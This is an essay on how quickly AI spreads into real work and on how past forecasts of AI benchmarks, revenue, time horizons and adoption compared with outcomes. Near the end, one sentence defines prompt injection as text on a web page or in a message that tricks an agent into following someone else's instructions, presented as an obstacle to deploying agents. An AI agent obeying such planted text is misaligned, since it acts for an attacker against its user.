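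Software is a hard test for the theory because it has few regulations and many enthusiastic users. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, accept that adoption there has been "exceptionally rapid". They divide the work into deciding what to build, writing it and taking responsibility for the result, and argue that AI has mostly sped up the writing. Earlier studies found that developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time on coding. If coding took no time, they could do between 1.1 and 2.6 times as much work.

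That ceiling holds only while people keep doing the rest of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to, partly because a decision that anyone can delegate to AI no longer gives a company an advantage, so people move on to harder decisions. They also think laws and professional norms can keep people accountable even if people are no longer technically needed. Their view is therefore partly a recommendation, as they acknowledge, and a company under pressure from competitors might not follow it.

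### Cotra's replies

Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined METR, questioned the theory in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan published in April 2025. Narayanan argues there that an agent has to learn to handle unusual situations by doing real tasks in real organisations, which takes time, especially where mistakes are expensive. A research assistant that writes a bad report wastes a few minutes, whereas a shopping agent can spend its user's money on the wrong thing.

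Cotra replied that models might learn most of what they need from games, code and simulations, where they can practice easily, and then adapt to real work from a few examples. She also suspected that unreliability came from one or two missing abilities, such as noticing one's own mistakes. If so, developers would not have to fix each kind of failure separately, and models could become able to do many jobs at about the same time. Narayanan agreed that successful transfer from simulations would be strong evidence against a speed limit, but he had seen no sign that existing models could become reliable just by using more computation.

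Cotra also argued for watching the least cautious adopters of AI, because the first drastic consequences depend on them, even though replacing the last human worker in medicine or law depends on the most cautious. She was most worried that AI companies would use their systems mainly to speed up their own research and put little effort into products for anyone else. The rest of the world would then see slow progress until much stronger systems arrived. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believed models had to learn from being used by the public. But he said that evidence of companies giving AI broad authority over their own work would substantially change his views, and both wanted more transparency about whether this is happening.

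Harmful uses are another exception to slow diffusion, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their argument for calm about misuse relies on strengthening defences rather than on slow diffusion.

### What fast adoption implies for each side

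Chatbots spread quickly because one person could start using them without asking anyone else to change. Coding agents spread quickly for the same reason, and programmers could often check the results with tests they already had. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes and Matricon, 2026) estimated that 22 to 29 percent of 128,018 GitHub projects used coding agents, only months after the tools appeared. A follow-up, *Agentic Very Much!* (2026), found them "already ubiquitous" in its sample of newly created projects. New projects have no old code or established routines to protect, much as new factories had no line shafts to replace.

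This speed counts against the view that people take decades to start using a new ability. It counts less strongly against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about effects, because the number of releases rose by only 30 percent. Other occupations also fit their theory better than software does. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report in *What Work Does Generative AI Do* that fewer than half of workers in most of these occupations use generative AI, even though many of the non-users do very similar work to the users.

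Cotra gives more weight to the fact that AI companies produce software themselves. Her scenario requires only these companies to reorganise around AI, and they have the strongest models, the most skilled users and few outside rules to slow them down. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic fits this part of her argument, since it attributed most of a doubling in the pace of progress to AI. But the companies have not neglected their products, which she feared would happen, and the public has been able to watch coding agents improve from release to release.

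The success of coding agents is also weak evidence for her claim that training on easy tasks will transfer to messier ones, because developers trained these models heavily on code. In 2025, Narayanan proposed a better test, which was whether an agent that had learned mostly in a laboratory could reliably do the shopping or plan a wedding. He would have found such an agent convincing even if it were too slow and expensive to sell.

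## The record of AI forecasts

Most of Cotra and Narayanan's claims about the speed of AI have no date, so they could argue for another decade without either having to concede. Since 2019, several groups have collected forecasts that anyone can check, each with a named measure, a deadline and often a probability. Many of the deadlines have passed. Forecasters mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests of language and mathematics, but they overestimated several other kinds of progress. One large group forecast AI's 2025 test scores fairly well.

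A single wrong forecast is weak evidence that the forecaster made a mistake, because even a sound 90 percent confidence range should miss the result one time in ten. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence.

### Four benchmarks in 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. The 60 to 70 participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years.

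| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition maths problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying pictures altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent ranges. Progress was slower than forecast on only one benchmark, which measures how well a model resists deliberate attempts to mislead it.

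The forecast for the best MATH score on 30 June 2022 was 12.7 percent. The best score was about 7 percent until that day, when Google published Minerva's score of 50.3 percent. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast would have been too high. When progress comes in jumps, a forecast for a fixed date can turn out slightly too high or far too low depending on whether a jump comes a day earlier or later.

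The later forecasts were also much too low, so the error was not mainly due to the timing of one announcement. The same forecasters expected scores on MATH of 21 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in 2025. The best score was 69.6 percent by June 2023 and 94.8 percent by the end of 2024, according to the Metaculus forecasting question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (Barnett, 2021). The last forecast on that question was 95 percent, but people could revise it until the deadline, so its accuracy is little evidence of foresight.

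Low effort may explain some of the error, since each benchmark's prize money came to about $80 per participant over four years. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score without such limits. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

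Steinhardt registered personal forecasts in July 2022 and evaluated the next round a year later. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) ranks the Metaculus crowd first, narrowly ahead of Steinhardt. The 2023 results fell well within the ranges both had expected. AI experts in another tournament came third, followed by that tournament's superforecasters and then the Hypermind forecasters. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5 percent, well below GPT-4's score of 86.4 percent, although Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that combining two existing methods should already give about 74 percent.

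In one method, Steinhardt listed possible improvements and estimated how much each would add to the MATH score. Steinhardt found a total gain of 14 percentage points easy to imagine, and the actual gain was 18. The reasoning was less accurate than the total, because Steinhardt had forgotten that new models usually train on more data, and had thought more about better prompts than about training a model on its own correct solutions, which probably contributed the most.

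### Opposite errors on different kinds of question

In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions for the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts showed no overall bias because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also seemed to overestimate economic indicators, such as the value of technology companies, though chance could explain that.

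Prieto warns against concluding that AI was advancing in tests but not in the world. Some of the computing questions were about the list of the top 500 supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations rather than for training AI. The number of papers published over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they cover a period when AI had fewer users.

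The forecasts were not very accurate in either direction. The tournament used a log score, which rewards forecasters for assigning high probability to values near the actual result. A score of zero is no better than spreading the probability evenly over the whole range. The tournament average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus, and about 30 percent of forecasts scored below zero. Forecasts for two years ahead scored about as well as those for less than a year. When forecasters were too optimistic, they tended to be far too optimistic, with the result more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of their forecast than between the 10th and the 50th.

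### Olympiad gold and the 2022 tournament

The best-known misses come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 169 people from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology, and others were superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. They forecast individually, then tried to persuade one another and could revise their answers.

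By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
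| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, and the superforecasters were further off. Some of their error came from not knowing about recent results. In the first round, they put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55 percent, though Minerva had just reached 50. Steinhardt suggests that they had missed the announcement, while the AI experts had apparently seen it. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the later round.

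Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error on climate technology, greatly overestimating progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes a year, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore be due to optimism as well as knowledge.

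### A good forecast for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the coming year, and Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. AI Digest had recruited the forecasters mostly through X and its newsletter. They were far from typical, as nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

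| Measure | Level when people forecast | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
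| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were nearly exact. The RE-Bench result is less certain than it looks, because it covers only five of the seven problems and nobody had tested some of the strongest models. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters predicted scores that were too high. Some had reasoned that scores usually rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve, but scores on this one stopped about ten points below where they expected them to level off.

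These people had an advantage over Steinhardt's forecasters, because forecasting a year ahead is much easier just after a new method appears than just before. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, so the later forecasters had just seen what reasoning training could do, and many updated their starting point to include it. Steinhardt's forecasters made their predictions in 2021, before Minerva's results existed.

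On Cybench, several forecasters ignored the existing trend, and many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would suggest their models were good at hacking. A similar mistake may have affected their forecasts of OpenAI's own risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons from medium to high in 2025, and it did. The forecasters were better at anticipating higher ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy, giving them chances of 60 and 65 percent.

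The revenue forecast was just over half the actual figure. The survey's starting figure was out of date, as the companies' combined revenue rate was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, while revenue actually grew almost fivefold. The respondents expected fast progress but still underestimated how much people would pay for AI. They also overestimated how much AI would worry the public relative to other problems.

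### A Millennium Prize Problem

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a larger and more permanent panel since June 2025. Its 339 experts include leading computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

In its second survey, from 18 August to 15 September 2025, the panel considered the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. The institute asked when AI would solve another or substantially help to. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the answers of the 277 experts who took part:

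| Deadline | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3 to 20% | About 45% or more |
| 2030 | 20% | 10 to 50% | About 65% or more |
| 2040 | 60% | 30 to 81% | 95% or more |

The 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public gave similar answers. About 14 months after the survey closed, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. If the median expert's 10 percent for 2027 is spread evenly over the time until the end of that year, it implies a chance of about 5 percent for a proof by November 2026.

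The medians imply a chance of roughly 4 to 7 percent in each year from 2025 to 2040. Forecasts of this shape suit an event that could happen at any time, like a breakthrough by a lone mathematician. They give little weight to the possibility that AI's mathematical ability improves so fast in one year that several old problems are solved at around the same time.

The question's wording complicates the comparison. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counted as solved only when the Clay Institute accepted the solution. The Clay Institute requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. A solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, so Mayland gave a probability of only 2 percent for 2027, but 40 percent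 for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040.

Under those rules, the Clay Institute could not recognise the November proof before late 2028, so the official answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no. The median expert's 10 percent will then look slightly too high, even though a proof arrived more than a year before the deadline. The 2030 answer is still open. The prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the first of the seven problems to be solved, came more than seven years after the proof was published.

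Some experts who gave low probabilities had these rules in mind, but others doubted that AI could do the mathematics at all. They argued that Olympiad problems take an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career and needs new concepts. The Clay Institute's president had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems. Events in November 2026 showed that this was wrong, or at least that it stopped being true much sooner than expected. Many of the more confident experts relied on a hint from Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that his company was close to solving one. He apparently meant the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, so even these experts did not foresee which problem would be solved.

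Forecasters on Metaculus had similar expectations. On a question opened in 2024, their median date for AI to settle one of the seven problems was December 2035, with a 26.5 percent chance before 2030. Only 17 people had answered. To count, the AI must work alone and the result must be published in a peer-reviewed journal, so the November proof does not resolve the question.

### The panel's 2026 update

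The panel's experts and superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact before the mathematical results of the autumn. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026 that repeated a question from the previous summer. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed.

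The panel also forecast when most of its own members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined artificial general intelligence as a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047. Both dates assume that it happens this century. Without that assumption, the experts' answers suggest a 50 percent chance only by the late 2050s.

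Surveys that Müller and Bostrom published in 2016 gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by around the middle of the century, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Definitions differ too much for a direct comparison, but this review finds that experts' estimates have generally moved earlier. Individual forecasters have also changed direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks people who publish their dates. Only one of them moved to an earlier date in 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They seem to have been following the news. If forecasters could tell in advance how the next year's news would change their estimates, they should already have changed them.

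When the survey opened, the best model on METR's time-horizon measure could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 percent reliability. The panel's median forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, METR's long-run rate. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3.1 hours, most of the increase the panel had expected by the end of the year.

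The median expert also expected an 80 percent horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes only one and a quarter doublings. Together, the experts' two answers mean that the horizon would keep doubling every seven months until December and then take two or three years to double again. Some may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but others probably did not notice that their answers implied one.

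### Self-driving cars

Forecasts for self-driving cars have been too optimistic. In September 2016 John Zimmer, then president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla did not start even a small robotaxi service until June 2025. In the last quarter of 2024, more than three years after Zimmer's deadline, self-driving cars provided about 0.27 percent of US ride-hailing trips, according to the baseline the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel.

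Zimmer and Musk ran companies that stood to gain from optimism, so their predictions are weak evidence of how well independent forecasters perform. But their error shows that a demonstration is a poor predictor of a working service. A car that drives itself well most of the time makes an impressive video, and it still needs the extra "nines" of reliability that Karpathy described before it can carry passengers without a human driver. The company then has to build the cars and get permission to use them in each city.

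The experts on the panel expect 7.3 percent of US ride-hailing trips to be driverless in 2027, which would require the 2024 share to triple every year. Mayland expects 2.2 percent, based on the share doubling every year. Mayland thinks AI abilities grow faster than people can put them to use, because regulators and factories limit how quickly that happens. The forecasts are close for 2030, when the same doubling gives 17.3 percent and the median expert expects 20 percent.

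### Which way forecasts err

Across these records, people most often underestimated how well language models would score on difficult tests. They tended to overestimate things that depend on construction, hardware or public opinion. The main exception is AI companies' revenue, which grew faster than even enthusiasts expected.

The benchmark errors are large partly because of the limits on scores. A record score cannot fall, so a cautious forecast has little room to be too high. When the MATH record was 6.9 percent, the forecast of 12.7 percent could have been at most 5.8 points too high but as many as 87 points too low. Large errors will therefore usually be underestimates, even if forecasters have no bias. This does not justify the low probabilities that people gave to all four results in the 2022 tournament, but it is a reason to give wide ranges that extend much further above the central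 forecast than below it.

### Experts, superforecasters and trend lines

Experts did better than superforecasters on all four AI questions in the 2022 tournament. Across all questions with known answers, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both far outperformed educated members of the public. Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups on the new panel mostly agreed in 2025, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress. By spring 2026, superforecasters predicted earlier dates than experts for both general intelligence and eight-hour tasks. Their caution about AI in 2022 may have come from a lack of familiarity that they have since overcome.

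Expertise alone may not be enough to forecast well either. Steinhardt had heard very low expectations for MATH from experts in casual conversation, and thinks experts did better in the tournament because they had to write down numbers and stood to gain from accuracy. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the 2025 scores no better than people who expected them later. The 2022 tournament also showed no link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so we cannot use a good record on benchmarks to decide whose views on the 2040s to trust.

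In 2022, neither group's individual forecasters beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, the usual measure of the spread between forecasters. The median slightly beat assuming no change, but not extending the trend. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites a long study that found a similar result in politics, where experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation.

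The test was easy for these rules, though, because many of the 38 questions covered unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have failed on the MATH benchmark, where it would have predicted a score of 7 percent. Extending trends can fail on AI too, as it did when revenue grew almost fivefold and when new methods made the 2021 extrapolation from model size wrong. In 2022 there was no trend in Olympiad medals to extend, because AI had never won one.

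A trend line is still a useful starting point because forecasters then have to justify departing from it. Ignoring the trend on Cybench contributed to the largest benchmark error in the 2025 survey. A forecaster who expects time horizons to stop doubling every few months should be able to say what will slow the growth.

### Few questions with related answers

All these conclusions rest on a small number of questions. Lists of successful predictions add little evidence because they often leave out how confident the forecasters were. The annual State of AI Report, for example, graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That record would be poor if its publishers had thought the predictions nearly certain, but excellent if they had thought them unlikely.

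The four AI results in the 2022 tournament were also related, because the rapid improvement of language models drove them all. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500, which would count heavily against both groups. But if any world in which AI won Olympiad gold by 2025 would also have produced the other three results, the combined chance would be the same as for the gold medal alone, about 1 in 43 for superforecasters and 1 in 12 for experts.

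The truth lies between these extremes, probably closer to the second. The superforecasters seriously misjudged how fast language models would improve, but this was largely one mistake that the tournament counted four times. The surprises of 2025 and 2026 came from the same few companies and similar training methods, so they don't provide many independent tests either.

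## Why the date of practical use is hard to forecast

A benchmark forecast predicts the best score on a given date. People making plans usually need to know when models will be good enough for a particular way of using them, such as delegating whole jobs to an agent. That date depends on how good the models have to be, which past scores don't show. A forecaster can therefore extrapolate a benchmark correctly and still be years wrong about when people will start to rely on the ability. Much of the uncertainty would remain even if everyone reasoned perfectly, but people also make predictable mistakes about growth and failure.

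### An unknown threshold

Suppose a model's ability, such as its time horizon, is now h and doubles every d months. If a new mode of use needs a level H, the wait is

d × log₂(H/h) months.

If the highest plausible value of H is k times the lowest, the range of possible dates is d × log₂(k) months wide. When k is 16, or four doublings, the range is 28 months wide if ability doubles every seven months and 16 months wide if it doubles every four. This uncertainty remains even if growth is perfectly regular and the forecaster knows its speed, and not knowing the speed widens the range further. If h is 5 hours, H is between 10 and 160 hours, and the doubling time is between four and seven months, the wait could be anywhere from 4 to 35 months.

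A factor of 16 may sound extreme, but ordinary differences between workplaces can produce a larger one. Take the programmer from the earlier example, whose job takes an hour by hand and who loses 70 minutes to every failure. METR's success curve, with β at 0.86 as before, converts the success rate needed at each review time into a time horizon:

| Time to instruct and review | Success rate needed | Time horizon needed | Arrival, if horizons double every 7 months | Arrival, if they double every 4 months |
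|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 29% | 21 minutes | Starting date | Starting date |
| 20 minutes | 43% | 43 minutes | 7 months later | 4 months later |
| 40 minutes | 71% | 2.9 hours | 21 months later | 12 months later |
| 55 minutes | 93% | 20 hours | 41 months later | 23 months later |

The job and the model are the same in every row, yet a team that only glances at the agent's work could start delegating more than three years before a team that has to check every line.

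The time horizon an agent needs for large projects is also uncertain. Cotra doubts that a software project that would take one person a year, or about 2,000 hours, requires an agent with a 2,000-hour horizon, because people normally break such projects into pieces. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some might plan and assign the work while others did it, and together they might manage a project of any size. At a seven-month doubling time, the 25-fold increase from 80 to 2,000 hours would take more than two and a half years. Cotra expects this division of labor to work only partly, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

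### A threshold revised in public

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Daniel Kokotajlo at first thought an automated coder would need a time horizon of three years at 80 percent reliability, but he cut that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

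Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. With simple exponential growth at that rate, dividing the threshold by three brings the date forward by about six months. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, so the lower threshold probably explains a substantial part of the change. But no experiment had shown that a one-year threshold was enough.

By August the group doubted that any finite time horizon corresponded to an automated coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months,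 and gives a date of May 2028.

This method is much less sensitive to the threshold, and raising it from 20 to 32 delays the forecast date by less than four months. Most of the uncertainty now comes from the estimate of present uplift. METR's trial found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low, while a survey of Anthropic's staff found an average of 4. The same calculation gives September 2027 if the present uplift is 4 and spring 2030 if it is 1.04.

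The three forecasters share a model and follow the same evidence, but their final ranges differ widely. Each gives a range with an 80 percent chance of containing the date, assuming development goes as fast as technically feasible. Kokotajlo's runs from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to 2070.

### Price, tools and the cost of errors

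The threshold can also move before models reach it. At the slower pace of progress, a testing tool that cut the programmer's review time from 40 minutes to 20 would make delegation happen 14 months sooner. A new law that made the programmer's employer liable for faulty code could delay it by as much.

AI can become practical at different times for different companies because of its price. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. If the price of the same work halved every six months, an employer who can spend $230 a day would have to wait about 40 months to afford it.

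Several obstacles may have to disappear before anyone can use an AI ability. In his 2025 conversation with Cotra about why useful personal assistants had taken so long, Narayanan recalled that when GPT-4 came out, everyone expected such agents "within a week" because they thought capability was the only obstacle. Developers then ran into unreliability, high costs, missing context and prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message tricks an agent into following someone else's instructions.

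If there are five such obstacles, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of being gone by the end of next year, the chance that all five will be gone is only 17 percent. A forecaster who considers only the model's ability will say 70 percent, and so will tend to predict practical use too early. Most of the missed forecasts on language benchmarks, by contrast, were too late.

### Benchmarks and delegated work

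Time horizons are measured on benchmark tasks, which may be easier for AI than the work people want to delegate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that in METR's November update the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Yet according to Udinmwen, OpenAI's own agents, working without human help, completed only 46 percent of delegated research tasks of two to four hours. They passed 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. A forecast based on average performance across all this work would poorly predict when agents will be useful for either kind.

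*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at 80 percent success, the time horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Either factor equals a little over five doublings, which would take about 20 months even if horizons doubled every four months.

The comparison is rough because Naam infers the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The choice of tasks also affects the internal figures, since people hand over harder jobs as agents improve. Cotra illustrates this problem with a milestone Steve Newman proposed, the share of open GitHub issues that AI solves. Once AI can solve one kind of issue, people use it for all issues of that kind. The issues left open are the ones it cannot solve, so the share can stay flat while the models get much better.

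Naam also finds that the gap widened between June and October. If the widening came from the models rather than from a change in the tasks, forecasters cannot correct for the gap by multiplying every benchmark horizon by the same number.

### Choosing which trend to extend

Even when forecasting a benchmark, people have to decide how much past data to use. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40.

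She later worked out what three defensible doubling times would have implied. Her calculations started at the beginning of January, but Opus 4.5 had come out on 24 November, so the last column repeats them from that date:

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast starting in January | Forecast starting in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | 19 hours |
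| 2024 to 2025 | 118 days | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 2025 only | About 3.5 months | 54 hours | 68 hours |

On 20 February, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, which it corrected to about 12 on 3 March. The model had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The estimate was very uncertain, but Cotra also looked at the results on individual tasks. Of 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four on every attempt. With ten months left in the year, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

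Explaining her mistakes, Cotra said she had relied on a remembered rule of two doublings a year and then adjusted the result upward, without calculating what the faster trends implied. She took the trend since 2024 seriously, yet her 80th percentile was below the 43 hours it gave. She hardly considered the even faster trend during 2025. She also dated the starting point to January, which left out more than a month of growth. She concluded that she would probably have done better to extend the trend from the previous year than the one from the previous seven.

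In March she guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year if METR could still measure it. The November report of about a working week is well above her January median and well below her March guess, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

Her advice to use the latest year would have worked for time horizons in 2026, but it isn't reliable in general. Someone who applied it to OpenAI's pretraining loss at the end of 2025 would have expected almost no improvement, just before the loss began to fall steeply. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the boost to time horizons from reinforcement learning would fade in 2026 or 2027, and in January 2026 nobody could know whether it would fade that year.

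Correcting for her previous errors would not have helped Cotra either. She had scored her 2025 forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found them too high on nearly every benchmark but far too low on AI companies' revenue. Raising her benchmark forecasts for 2026 would have gone against that record.

### Abilities that nobody asked about

Extrapolation needs some existing performance to start from, and the most important new abilities may have none. In 2016, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, published a table in *Harvard Business Review* listing what AI could do. It paired inputs with outputs, such as a loan application with whether the applicant would repay, or an audio clip with its transcript. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, notes that the table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation,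 programming and mathematics. By 2025 these were among the abilities people cared about most.

Ng was describing the present, so the omissions are not failed predictions. Still, anyone who had extended each row of the table by nine years would have predicted better transcripts and fewer bad loans but not a coding agent, because the table had no row for one. Researchers were already working on reading comprehension and image generation in 2016, so some early scores existed. But a forecaster would have had to guess which of hundreds of research problems would turn into products.

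Erdil finds the same mistake in forecasts by economists, who imagined future AI as a better version of the method then in use. In 2013 Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could specify in rules. After machine learning overturned that assumption, a popular book described AI as "prediction machines", just before systems that generate text and images became dominant.

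For tasks that AI cannot yet do at all, Erdil recommends reasoning from how hard they are. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so 10²⁴ operations should be enough to train a system with human abilities, given a good enough algorithm. The largest training runs passed that amount around 2023, but finding the algorithm is harder. Erdil supposes that the search will take somewhere between the computation that people have used so far, at most about 10³⁰ operations, and the computation that evolution could have used, at most 10⁴⁵. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall within any of the 15 factors of ten in between, a thousandfold increase in computation by 2030 would cover three of them and give a 20 percent chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10 percent to allow for errors in the model, but regards the result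 as conservative.

This argument is a useful reply to anyone who thinks AI will never do something because it cannot do it now, but it is much less useful for predicting dates. The 20 percent comes almost entirely from the assumption that every factor of ten is equally likely, and the calculation concerns human-level AI in general. Nobody could have used it in 2016 to predict whether AI would be able to do programming or wedding planning first, although Erdil suggests that AI will do best where it has more data than people have and where people have not evolved a special skill.

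### Errors about growth and failure

People who extrapolate by eye usually underestimate exponential growth. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed people an index of pollution that went from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked for its value five years later. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 a year, so the correct answer was roughly 22,000. In experiments of this kind, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Instructions about exponential growth did not improve their answers.

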